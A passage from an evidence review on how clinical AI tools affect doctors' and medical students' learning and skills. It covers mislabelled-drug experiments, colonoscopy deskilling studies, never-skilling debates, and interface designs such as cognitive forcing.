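| Expected recovery, whole group | 65% | 48% | 70% | 70% |
| Physicians' rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| **True effect** | **50** | **50** | **0** | **0** |

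In both experiments, the physicians followed the labels when they chose whom to treat, and ended up believing them. When the drug worked, the average physician left 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and six or seven of those would have recovered with the drug.

Selective treatment also hid the error. In the first experiment, the "highly sensitive" patients recovered more often (about 65%, compared with 48% of the others) only because more of them had received the drug. A physician who noticed this difference would have taken it as confirmation of the labels. To detect the error, she had to compare treated and untreated patients within each label, but she had only about three untreated patients in the "highly sensitive" group. If one in five patients recovers without the drug, there is about an even chance that none of the three will.

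There were too few untreated patients for even a perfect analyst to tell whether the drug's effect really differed between the two labelled groups. Given the number of patients the average physician treated under each label, chance alone would make the drug's apparent effect differ between the groups by 29 points or more about a third of the time. So a physician who had good reason to trust the AI at the start could reasonably still have trusted it after 60 patients. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that their participants probably assumed somebody had validated the system.

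The physicians had less excuse for believing in the useless drug. Across both labels, the average physician in the second experiment saw about 34 treated and 26 untreated patients, enough to place the drug's effect within roughly 24 percentage points of zero. Yet their ratings were almost the same as in the first experiment, where the true effect was 50 points. In both experiments, 70% of treated patients recovered. The physicians seem to have judged the drug mainly by the patients who took it and largely ignored those who recovered without it. Some may have understood "effective" to mean how often treated patients got better, which would make their answers more reasonable, but they would still have been misled about whether to prescribe it.

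In the first experiment, neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor how reliable they thought this system was predicted which patients they treated. The participants were online survey respondents who said they were doctors, with 13 years of experience on average. Nobody saw the same patients without labels, so the experiments can't separate the AI's influence from the ordinary tendency to overrate treatments.

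The labels in these experiments came without reasons, so the experiments tested learning from outcomes but not the effect of explanations. Adding a reason, such as "carries a certain gene", would not have changed the recovery rates, but it might have given a sceptical physician something to question or made the label more convincing.

Outcomes in real practice can be harder to interpret than those in these experiments. If a doctor gives antibiotics after a sepsis alarm and the patient recovers, the doctor may never find out whether the antibiotics worked or the patient never had sepsis. A hospital is better placed to judge the alarm because it can pool records from many doctors. The 105 physicians in the first experiment saw a total of 6,300 patients, and anyone who pooled their records and grouped them by label and treatment would have found that the labels were worthless. With real patients,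 an analyst would also have to account for the other reasons doctors treat some people and not others.

### Learning the AI's mistakes

AI advice can still affect people's decisions after it is withdrawn, even if it came without explanations or feedback. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) taught 86 medical students a simple rule for diagnosing an invented disease. Each tissue sample was a grid of dark and light cells, and for about half the students a sample was positive if most of its cells were dark. (The colours were reversed for the rest.) After all the students had practised the rule, half of them classified 60 samples with an AI's label above each one, and the other half did so without AI. The AI was right except on samples with 40% dark cells, which it always called positive.

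While using the AI, students misclassified 35% of the samples that were 40% dark, compared with 1% in the group without it. Everyone then classified 25 new samples without AI. The students who had used it still misclassified 26% of the samples that were 40% dark, compared with 1% in the other group. They also gave the label the AI had wrongly used for those samples to 76% of samples that were exactly half dark, compared with 39% in the other group, although the AI had never labelled a half-dark sample for them.

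The students' unassisted decisions on new cases had changed, so they had learned something, but most of the change was for the worse. On all the other samples they made almost no errors, compared with about 2% in the group without AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that a single shift in the students' rule could produce both results. A student who now called a sample positive at 35% dark cells instead of 50% would be right about every clear case and wrong about the samples with 40%.

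The samples were only coloured squares, and the test came straight after the practice, so the habit might have faded within days. Even so, a label alone could displace a rule that the students had been taught and could apply almost perfectly. The students who made the most errors also rated the AI as most helpful. A hospital trainee who uses a system with a consistent fault could carry the fault into her own practice, and then find the system more convincing because its advice matches her own judgement.

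### Does feedback help?

The students in that experiment never learned which answers were right. In a later experiment, Cabitza and Vicente (2026) had 289 medical students make simulated diagnoses with an AI's help and then without it. One group saw the AI's advice, another saw the advice with the AI's confidence, and a third group found out after every case whether they and the AI had been right. Some cases depended on a diagnostic criterion that the researchers had not told the students about, so the experiment comes close to testing whether people can learn a new diagnostic sign from an AI.

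Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues went back to the data. The table gives the students' accuracy once the AI was off.

| | Advice | Advice with confidence | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden criterion (30 cases) | 48.0% | 46.2% | 55.7% |
| Known criteria (40 cases) | 78.3% | 80.1% | 74.2% |
| **All cases** | **65.3%** | **65.5%** | **66.3%** |

The feedback group scored about 8 points higher than the advice group on the hidden-criterion cases (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 15.1), and Cabitza and Vicente took this as evidence that the students had learned from the AI. But the correct answer to all 30 of those cases was "positive", so a student could score higher either by recognising the hidden sign or by becoming more willing to answer "positive" when one of the known criteria was present.

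Results on the other cases make it look quite likely that students given feedback simply became more inclined to answer "positive". Compared with the advice group, they got about two more of the 30 hidden-criterion cases right and one or two fewer of the 40 others, which such a shift could produce. The experiment can't rule out that some students learned the hidden sign. To test this, the researchers would have needed matching negative cases without the sign. They also assigned students to groups by month of birth, which is not strictly random.

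### Learning from explanations

Explanations could teach more than labels or bare feedback because they show a learner what to look for, but it seems to matter whether they come with the answer. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) describes three experiments, published by Gajos and Mamykina in 2022, in which people judged the nutrients in meals. People learned when the AI explained what was relevant but made no recommendation, so they had to reach the answer themselves. They also learned from a correct explanation given after their own answer. But when they answered first and then saw the AI's recommendation with its explanation, they learned no more than people who were only told whether they had been right.

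A likely reason is that people who already have the answer have little need to work through the explanation. Nearly all the clinical systems described so far give the two together. A system that gave only the explanation might prompt a trainee to compare the lactate with the blood pressure and leave her to decide whether the patient has sepsis. Few hospitals would want to withhold a diagnosis from a doctor treating a sick patient, but a teacher using old cases could easily withhold it from trainees.

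Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students who had not yet begun clinical training. According to an editorial by Ong, Sui and colleagues (2026), *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the students answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. One group had no AI help, another had accurate explanations from a language model, and a third had flawed explanations that sounded authoritative. The flawed explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while the accurate ones did not significantly raise it. Students with flawed explanations also tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong.

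Teng and colleagues conclude that for novices, false explanations do more harm than true ones do good. But with fewer than 40 students per group on average, the trial could have missed a useful benefit like the one the Chinese students got from GPT-4o's correct reasons. More importantly, the trial measured answers that students gave with assistance, so it doesn't show what they would have remembered a month later. It is still good evidence that students can't easily tell a false explanation from a true one.

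### A training trial with ultrasound

The most encouraging result comes from prenatal ultrasound. Cleft lip and palate affect about one birth in 700, so a trainee may see few cases in years of work. In *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Fetal Orofacial Clefts and Advancing Medical Education* (2026), Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe an AI that names the view in each scan, draws boxes around structures such as the upper lip, and suggests a diagnosis. They tested it as a training tool with 12 trainees and 12 junior radiologists, randomly assigning half of each group to train with it.

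Once a week for four weeks, all participants studied 20 cases, with or without the AI, and then took a 300-case exam. Two hundred of the exam cases were the same every week and 100 were new. The AI's help was part of the study sessions, so the exams appear to measure unassisted performance.

| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees: sensitivity, repeated cases | 68–72% | 55–63% |
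| Radiologists: sensitivity, repeated cases | 86–90% | 77–83% |
| Trainees: accuracy, new cases | 90.9% | 89.5% (p = 0.23) |
| Radiologists: accuracy, new cases | 97.1% | 95.8% (p = 0.01) |

On the new cases, which test learning better than the repeated ones, the radiologists who had trained with AI made about a third fewer errors, but the trainees' gain could be due to chance. Most of the much larger differences on the repeated cases were not significant either, because each group had only six people. The first exam came after the first study session, so some of the difference may have existed before the training began.

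Even if the gain is real, the explanations may not have caused it. The AI groups saw boxes and diagnoses together, and the system was right on about 99% of cases in its internal test, so its diagnoses worked almost like an answer key. A group that saw the correct diagnosis without the boxes would have shown whether the boxes helped people learn. The trial is still a promising use of AI, because it let people practise on a rare condition using cases with known diagnoses.

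### A year of supervised practice

*AI literacy mediates AI assisted diagnosis participation and critical thinking* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) followed 372 Chinese medical students through 12 months of hospital rotations, in which they used AI diagnostic tools under senior doctors' guidance. The students filled in questionnaires at the start, after six months and at the end. Those who reported taking part in more AI-assisted diagnosis at the start later rated their critical thinking more highly, even after the researchers adjusted for earlier ratings. A difference of one standard deviation in participation was associated with critical thinking ratings about a quarter of a standard deviation higher.

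Yang and colleagues argue that students first learn how AI works and where it fails, which then improves their reasoning. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The students rated themselves, and nobody tested whether they could diagnose better without the AI. There was no comparison group without AI, and average ratings of critical thinking would probably have risen during a year on the wards anyway. Conscientious students may also both use new tools more and improve faster.

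The figures for the proposed pathway are also inconsistent. The paper attributes 38% of the association to knowledge of AI, but its estimates (0.142 out of a total of 0.237) give 60%. Multiplying the two steps of the pathway (0.341 and 0.289) gives 0.099, or 42% of the total.

This study's results don't conflict with those of Teng and colleagues' trial, because this study looked at how students rated their own thinking, while the trial looked at how students answered questions with help. Ong and colleagues still try to reconcile the two. They suggest that the supervised students may have benefited because experienced doctors helped them question the AI, while the students in the trial used it alone. Supervision may well help, but neither study measured learning.

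### Reasons that can be checked and reasons that teach

A clinician can check an explanation that matches what she already knows, but she learns little from it. A reason that is new to her might teach her something, but she can't check it on the spot, and better experiments won't remove this difficulty. For example, a doctor who reads that a lactate of 3.6 raises the risk of sepsis can confirm the lactate result, but she already knew the rule. The "reassuring" white cell count on the ImmunoScore's sample screen might be new to her, but it would teach her something false.

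A clinician can't quickly learn from experience which of the AI's new reasons are true. Suppose an unfamiliar sign keeps appearing in the AI's explanations, and 60% of patients with the sign have the disease, compared with 40% of similar patients without it. To have an 80% chance of confirming this useful difference from her own patients, she would need about 190 of them, half with the sign, and a settled diagnosis for each. At two patients a week, that would take nearly two years. Meanwhile, she would be treating patients based on the AI's advice, which could distort the outcomes, as it did for Vinas and colleagues' physicians.

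Some explanations fall in between. The phobia of bridges that some of the Danish psychologists had overlooked was a familiar kind of reason, and they could check it immediately. They may have learned from the reminder to read the questionnaires more carefully, but they learned nothing new about phobias.

The difficulty is smaller for trainees, because most of what is new to them is already known in medicine. A student who doesn't know why a break in the line of the upper lip matters can ask a senior radiologist or open a textbook. This may be the best argument for supervision, since a supervisor can confirm the true reasons and correct the false ones before they become habits, which the student can't do alone.

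A sign that only the model has found is a research question for an experienced specialist. Researchers would first have to show that the sign predicts the disease in patients from other hospitals, and that it doesn't merely reflect the make of scanner or the way doctors treat such patients. They could then teach it to clinicians and test them without the AI, on cases with and without the sign. Cabitza and Vicente's hidden-criterion experiment was a laboratory version of this last step, and it shows how easily the step can go wrong, because all its test cases were positive.

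Expert players of the board game Go have learned new things from machines. Vicente and colleagues cite an analysis by Shin and colleagues of players' moves before and after AlphaGo, a program that outplayed the best humans. The players' decisions became more accurate and more original. But doctors can't experiment on patients the way a Go player can try an unfamiliar move in a practice game, where the only risk is losing. The results of doctors' decisions also take longer to appear and are harder to interpret.

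### Practice that requires checking

If people learn mainly by working things out, they may learn less from an accurate AI than from an inaccurate one because they have less reason to check it. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox, and in October 2026 proposed a theory of when it should occur. The theory concerns people who judge whether evidence supports a claim, then read a correct explanation from a source other than the AI. It would need adapting for diagnosis, but its central distinction is easy to apply there.

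Trattner separates tasks that a learner can complete by copying the AI from tasks that require checking its answer. Suppose an AI reports that the evidence is insufficient to show that a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise, because the only trial was in athletes. A learner asked for a verdict can repeat the AI's, but a learner asked which change to the trial would alter the verdict has to notice who was in it. In medicine, a teacher could show a trainee the AI's diagnosis of sepsis and ask which of four altered test results would make sepsis much less likely. This wouldn't work if the screen also displayed a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would change the diagnosis, because the trainee could copy the answer from it.

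The theory has a simple mathematical form. A learner's belief in the AI's reliability starts from what she has been told and moves towards what she sees:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\kappa\rho_0+m}{\kappa+n}$$

Here *ρ₀* is the stated reliability, *n* is the number of verdicts she has seen and *m* is the number that proved right. The constant *κ* is the number of verdicts that would carry as much weight with her as the statement does. If somebody tells her that the AI is right 80% of the time, *κ* is 10, and the next 30 verdicts are all right, her estimate rises to 38/40, or 95%. A warning that an AI makes mistakes therefore wears off if she doesn't see any.

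The more reliable a clinician thinks the AI is, the less often she checks its advice, unless the task forces her to. Each check strengthens her memory of the rule by one unit, even if she gets the answer wrong. Reading the explanation without checking adds only a fraction of a unit, *ε*. The memory fades between uses. An invented example with 40 practice cases, which ignores this fading, shows how much the strength of her memory depends on *ε*.

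| Total strengthening after 40 cases | *ε* = 0.1 | *ε* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the AI, checks 20% of cases | 11.2 | 30.4 |
| Doubts the AI, checks 60% of cases | 25.6 | 35.2 |
| Task requires a check every time | 40 | 40 |

Compulsory checking more than triples what a trusting learner retains if reading teaches little, but the benefit is modest and may not justify the extra time if reading teaches almost as much as checking. Trattner assumes that reading teaches little (a small *ε*) but concedes that this is least plausible for novices, who learn well from worked examples. The theory may therefore apply better to junior doctors, who can already attempt the check, than to first-year students.

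So far Trattner has tested the theory only in simulations, which can show what follows from its assumptions but not whether they are true. The theory also makes a testable prediction that telling learners the AI makes mistakes should improve their unassisted judgement months later if they can copy the AI, but should make no difference if the task already forces them to check. If the warning helped even when the task forced checking, doubt would be improving judgement in some way other than prompting checks, perhaps by making people read the feedback more closely.

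Gajos and Mamykina's result fits the general idea, since people learned from explanations when they had no recommendation to copy. Trattner doesn't count it as a test, because the theory assumes that a correct explanation from another source follows every case. That assumption also limits where hospitals could use the method, since a doctor on a ward may wait days for a firm diagnosis or never get one. Compulsory checks are therefore better suited to teaching sessions with past cases.

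Yang and colleagues make a related suggestion, that medical schools should assess students on how they justify accepting or rejecting an AI's advice. If the AI gave only a diagnosis, students would have to check it to justify their decision. But students could copy the reasons from a system that writes them out, so the teacher would have to collect the students' reasons before showing them the AI's.

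## Does routine use of AI weaken clinicians' own skills?

Compulsory checks may help junior doctors build skills, but experienced clinicians could lose skills they already have. Deskilling means that clinicians lose an ability because they rely on AI. Never-skilling means that trainees don't acquire an ability because AI did the work during their training. The evidence for deskilling comes mainly from one study of colonoscopy, and two later studies did not find the same loss. Some teachers worry more about never-skilling, but there is even less evidence for it.

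### Four Polish clinics

During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the proportion of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. Doctors with higher rates tend to prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The software was on some days and off on others because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre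 after the introduction because staff were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma found | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% CI 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients before and after were similar, the endoscopists were missing adenomas in about one in five patients in whom they would previously have found them. They still found about six advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies, but the numbers were too small to rule out a fall of almost half.

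Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, calls the result sobering in *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. He says the software "became something of a crutch".

### What else changed that winter

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of 2022, starting on 1 January. The clinics used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. If the extra patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even without any change in the endoscopists' skill. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted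 for the patients' age and sex. But they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, so they could only partly adjust for differences in risk. They also had no record of how long the endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, so they couldn't tell whether the endoscopists hurried when the clinics were busier.

Lost skill alone does not easily explain the results with AI on. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised detection by about a fifth. A similar gain would have taken the Polish rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the actual rate was 25.3%. The data fit several explanations. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the endoscopists may have searched less carefully even with AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in them did their unassisted colonoscopies after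 they had started to rely on it.

The fall was also uneven. Among the 14 male endoscopists, the rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be due to chance. Among the five women, it went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The women did about a quarter of the colonoscopies but accounted for roughly two-thirds of the shortfall. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they were initially highest. Some of this is probably regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high rate to be followed by a more ordinary one. That can explain why some groups fell more than others, but it doesn't easily explain why rates fell at all four centres.

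A comparison group of similar clinics that had no AI that winter would have resolved many of these doubts by providing the "never AI" average in Wang and Baiocchi's formula for the skilling effect.

### Lost skill or less attention

Even if AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any ability. People with decades of experience are unlikely to forget within three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image when AI was marking polyps. An endoscopist used to waiting for a marker may search less actively when AI is unavailable. Such a habit harms patients as much as lost skill would, but it should be easier to reverse.

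Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the study, prefer to call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and turn their attention to others, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They consider this safe as long as hospitals preserve the skills clinicians need when the tool is off or wrong. But the study doesn't support their claim that reallocation is "already happening", because Budzyń and colleagues measured what the endoscopists stopped finding and not whether they got better at anything else.

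In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggested that the study may have missed some harm because its detection rate left out sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that are hard to see and can also become cancerous. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agreed that the loss might be greater for these lesions. They described their study as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

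The software marked polyps without giving reasons, so the study can't show whether explanations would have protected the endoscopists' skill. Budzyń and colleagues list explainable AI among the remedies that researchers should test, but the later colonoscopy studies didn't test it. Explanations may not help with this task, because the difficult part is noticing a small growth on a moving image, and an explanation beside the marker appears only after the software has found the growth. Explanations might do more to preserve the next skill, judging what kind of growth it is.

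### Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was completely removed. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis of the tissue. Mori also co-authored the Polish study.

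| Polyp of 5 mm or more found | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced group while it was on. After it was turned off, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. The less experienced group's apparent gain almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which endoscopist did each colonoscopy (odds ratio 1.03, 95% CI 0.79 to 1.34), because those who had found more polyps from the start did a larger share of the later colonoscopies. For the experienced group, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so a fall of about five percentage points is still possible. The Norwegian result therefore contradicts the Polish one less clearly than "no deskilling" suggests.

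Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any bad habit may have worn off. But a Japanese study whose endoscopists were also still using AI found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI held steady among endoscopists who started with low rates and improved among those who started with high ones. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that the study covered 53 endoscopists and 4,712 colonoscopies.

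An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the Japanese study the "first robust evidence" that AI doesn't deskill endoscopists. It also wrongly reports that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced endoscopists, when everyone in that study was experienced. As the editorial acknowledges, the Japanese study took place at a single hospital, and the team included developers of the software. Endoscopists could also have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could mask some harm caused by AI.

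A letter about the Japanese data, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points to a different problem. Endoscopists working without AI found significantly more large adenomas than those working with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may distract endoscopists with trivial growths. A difference in the patients seems at least as likely, since invasive cancers are usually harder to overlook than small polyps and patients were not randomly assigned to rooms. Still, the letter is right that a detection rate can stay high while endoscopists get worse at finding the growths that matter most.

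In a review across medicine, Sánchez found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Sánchez classes it as a "signal", the label for findings that rest on one study or on a design open to other explanations. All three colonoscopy studies concern a visual search that lasts a few minutes, so they provide little evidence about whether a physician who discusses every difficult patient with a language model becomes worse at diagnosis.

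### Skills that trainees never acquire

In August 2025, Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin discussed never-skilling in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. OnlineMedEd, a medical education company, credits their paper with establishing the field's vocabulary, including a third term, mis-skilling, which means adopting an AI's errors as one's own reasoning. The medical students who kept misclassifying samples after they stopped using a faulty AI were mis-skilled in this sense.

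Keren, Desai and West made the best-known case for worrying about never-skilling in a May 2026 JAMA viewpoint, "Promoting Clinical Expertise in the Age of AI: No Struggle ...". According to *No Struggle, No Doctor*, a blog post about the viewpoint, they argue that doctors become experts by repeatedly working through uncertainty. A trainee has to identify the important findings, list possible diagnoses, revise the list when a test result comes back, and sometimes discover that the obvious answer was wrong. AI can now propose a diagnosis before the trainee has done any of this. Keren and colleagues therefore consider never-skilling a bigger risk than deskilling. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) compares never-skilling to learning to drive with the autopilot always on.

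There are good reasons to take the argument seriously. An experienced doctor who gets rusty can probably recover with practice, but a trainee who never learned a skill has no earlier ability to regain. This failure to learn, called never-skilling, is also harder to notice. A hospital can compare an experienced doctor with her own earlier results, but it can judge a trainee only against trainees who learned without AI, and those are becoming scarce. According to the AAMC, more than 80% of American physicians now use AI in their work, over twice the proportion in 2023.

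There is little direct evidence, though, and it doesn't clearly suggest harm. The prenatal ultrasound trial found no loss of unassisted skill in people who had trained with AI. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching kidney wounds with a surgical robot while AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take. They did better than the control group even in sessions without the guidance. However, both systems were teaching tools, and the surgical trainees still had to make every stitch themselves. The viewpoint is about tools that replace the trainee's own thinking, and a trial of those would have to follow trainees for months or years.

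The Norwegian study comes closest to following trainees through everyday use, but it is inconclusive. Three of the seven less experienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after AI was removed. It also had no group that trained without AI, so it can't show whether the trainees would have improved more without it.

### Would it matter?

Some doctors think medicine can do without certain skills. Wachter no longer knows how to read a map and doesn't mind. In the Newsweek article *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade of the MetroHealth System recalls worrying that young colleagues trained in laparoscopic surgery, which uses small cuts, might not be able to deal with complications because "they don't know how to open the abdomen." Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without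 opening the abdomen.

The comparison is a fair reason not to assume that every old skill is worth keeping. But Chehade's worry faded because surgeons became able to deal with the new technique's failures by using the technique itself. When AI advice is wrong, the clinician often has to catch the error. The dermatology physicians who consulted CORA needed confidence in their own diagnosis to resist a wrong answer that came with a convincing citation. A doctor needs some diagnostic skill every time she decides whether to believe an AI, whereas a laparoscopic surgeon can usually do without open surgery.

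A stronger version of the view avoids this objection by leaving the doctor out of the decision. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a JAMA article by the investor Vinod Khosla, the health technology executive Neal Khosla and the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel. They expect doctors to lose skill as AI improves, and argue that AI working alone may eventually outperform doctors who use it. If they are right about a particular task, doctors' loss of skill at it matters only when the AI is unavailable. It makes least sense to rely on doctors to catch the AI's mistakes while letting the skill they need to do so decline.

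Even when an AI tool works well, its overall benefit can depend on how often it is available. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by a fifth, from 28.4% to about 34%, but getting used to it lowers unassisted detection to 22.4%. Detection would then be 5.7 percentage points higher with AI and 6.0 points lower without it, so the clinic would have to use AI in more than about 51% of colonoscopies to increase detection overall. Under these assumptions, installing it in every room would lead to higher overall detection than installing it in half of them.

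### What hospitals and medical schools are doing

Hospitals have started to introduce safeguards, as Diaz (2026) reports in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma*. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, an American hospital system, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees. *Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, allows students on clinical placements to use only approved tools, and only for approved educational purposes such as practising clinical reasoning.

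Teachers are also changing how students work. AAMC describes a teacher at George Washington University who sometimes has students solve problems with their laptops closed. It also describes guidance at the University of Georgia that students should use their brain first and AI second. *Questions on AI in education* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin's medical school, reports that students at Johns Hopkins work through AI-generated cases and then defend their diagnoses in a dialogue with the AI tool.

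Other measures are still mostly proposals. In AAMC's *Artificial intelligence in medical education*, Wachter argues that trainees should learn to write a note and list possible diagnoses before they get tools that do both for them. For practising clinicians, he suggests turning AI off periodically or having it sometimes ask for their opinion first. *Training future endoscopists*, a survey of American trainees, suggests trainees should reach a set standard at finding polyps unaided before they use AI. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to schedule practice without AI and to separately audit performance with and without it.

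None of these sources reports testing whether such a measure preserves unassisted skill. The colonoscopy studies provide limited evidence about AI-free sessions. The Polish endoscopists continued to do 47% of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell. If AI caused that fall, regular unassisted work was not enough to prevent it. In Japan, detection held steady or improved with a similar mix of assisted and unassisted work. Neither study tested deliberate practice, in which someone tells endoscopists afterwards what they missed.

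Hospitals can monitor unassisted detection rates for a large department, but not for an individual endoscopist. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% in one endoscopist's detection rate, a hospital would need more than 800 of her unassisted colonoscopies from before AI was introduced and as many from afterwards. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 before and 34 after. Wachter points out that airline pilots take simulator tests every six months. A similar test for endoscopists could use recorded examinations with known polyps. It would need far fewer cases because every recording could contain a polyp, but it wouldn't show how well endoscopists steer the camera.

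## How can a system be designed so that clinicians can question it?

Even a clinician who keeps her diagnostic skill can correct an AI only if the software gives her something to dispute and she takes the time to dispute it. Most of the systems described so far show their advice, with or without reasons, and leave her to accept or reject it. Other designs let her ask the software questions, or make her think about the patient before she sees its answer.

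### An exchange about one patient

The model estimated a 62% risk of sepsis for the invented 71-year-old woman with a fever, a systolic pressure of 98 and a lactate of 3.6. Suppose her doctor has noticed a swollen left calf, which isn't in the record, and suspects a clot in the lung. Before opening the AI's advice, the doctor writes down that a clot seems about as likely as sepsis.

She first asks why the system suggests sepsis rather than a clot. The list of factors doesn't explain this. Lactate ranks first because it raised the predicted risk most, but a large clot can also raise lactate and lower blood pressure, so neither finding helps much to distinguish the two. A useful answer would focus on findings that are more common in one condition than the other. The table does this with invented likelihood ratios, assuming that the findings are independent of each other within each diagnosis.

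| | Odds of sepsis against a clot |
|---|---|
| Starting odds for patients like her | 6 to 1 |
| Temperature of 38.4 °C | × 3 |
| Lactate of 3.6 | × 1 |
| Systolic pressure of 98 | × 1 |
| Clear chest X-ray | ÷ 3 |
| Swollen calf, added by the doctor | ÷ 6 |
| **Result** | **1 to 1** |

Without the calf finding, the odds would still be 6 to 1 in favour of sepsis. The software can produce such a table only if its developers included both conditions. A model trained to distinguish sepsis from everything else gives no estimate for a clot.

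Next the doctor changes an input. The nurse had trouble drawing the blood, which can raise a lactate reading, so the doctor replaces the reading of 3.6 mmol/L with 1.6. In the simple additive version of the model, each mmol/L adds 0.5 to the log-odds, so the risk falls from 62% to 38%, below the alarm threshold of 50%. Because the alarm depends on a measurement the doctor doubts, she repeats the lactate test.

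She also asks how the model has done on similar patients. The hospital finds 50 past alarms for people over 65 with a high lactate and a clear chest X-ray, and 26 of those people (52%) had sepsis. With only 50 patients, the true figure could be from about 38% to 66%. A stricter definition of "similar" would match the current patient more closely but leave fewer patients to count.

The doctor orders a scan for a clot, starts antibiotics in the meantime, and records that she disagrees with the alarm because of the calf and the X-ray. A colleague reviews such notes every month, once the diagnoses are known. A single note proves little, but if doctors had cited a swollen leg in 30 disagreements, and 20 of those patients turned out to have clots, the hospital would have good reason to add leg swelling to the model. The reviewer should also check some cases in which the doctor agreed with the AI,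 because a review of disagreements alone would never find errors that the doctor and the AI both made.

Researchers have tested several parts of this exchange separately. The studies described here did not test reviewing recorded disagreements, although this is probably the easiest part to add.

### Making clinicians think first

Asking the doctor to note her own estimate is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing software to interrupt quick acceptance. The software can ask for the user's answer first, impose a wait, or show advice only on request. Buçinca and colleagues tested all three in 2021, with online participants making decisions about nutrition. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) note in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* that people in that experiment often deferred even to wrong suggestions unless the interface forced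 them to deliberate. Deliberating took more effort, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. These results don't show how clinicians would behave, and in Xu and colleagues' experiment the order of advice did not significantly affect physicians' final accuracy.

Federico Cabitza, who also ran the hidden-criterion experiment with medical students, and his colleagues have proposed a broader version called frictional AI. The software deliberately makes agreement harder, for example by showing relevant past cases without a verdict. The two imaging studies that found a protective effect in Ud Din and colleagues' review give the idea some support.

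However, tests of Cabitza's designs have been small. Ud Din and colleagues rate any study with fewer than 10 clinicians as at high risk of bias, and any with 10 to 19 as at moderate risk or worse. They admit that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, but small studies can miss real benefits. If 15 clinicians each try a new design and their individual gains have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average gain has a margin of error of nearly 7 points either way, so the study would probably miss a true benefit of 3 points.

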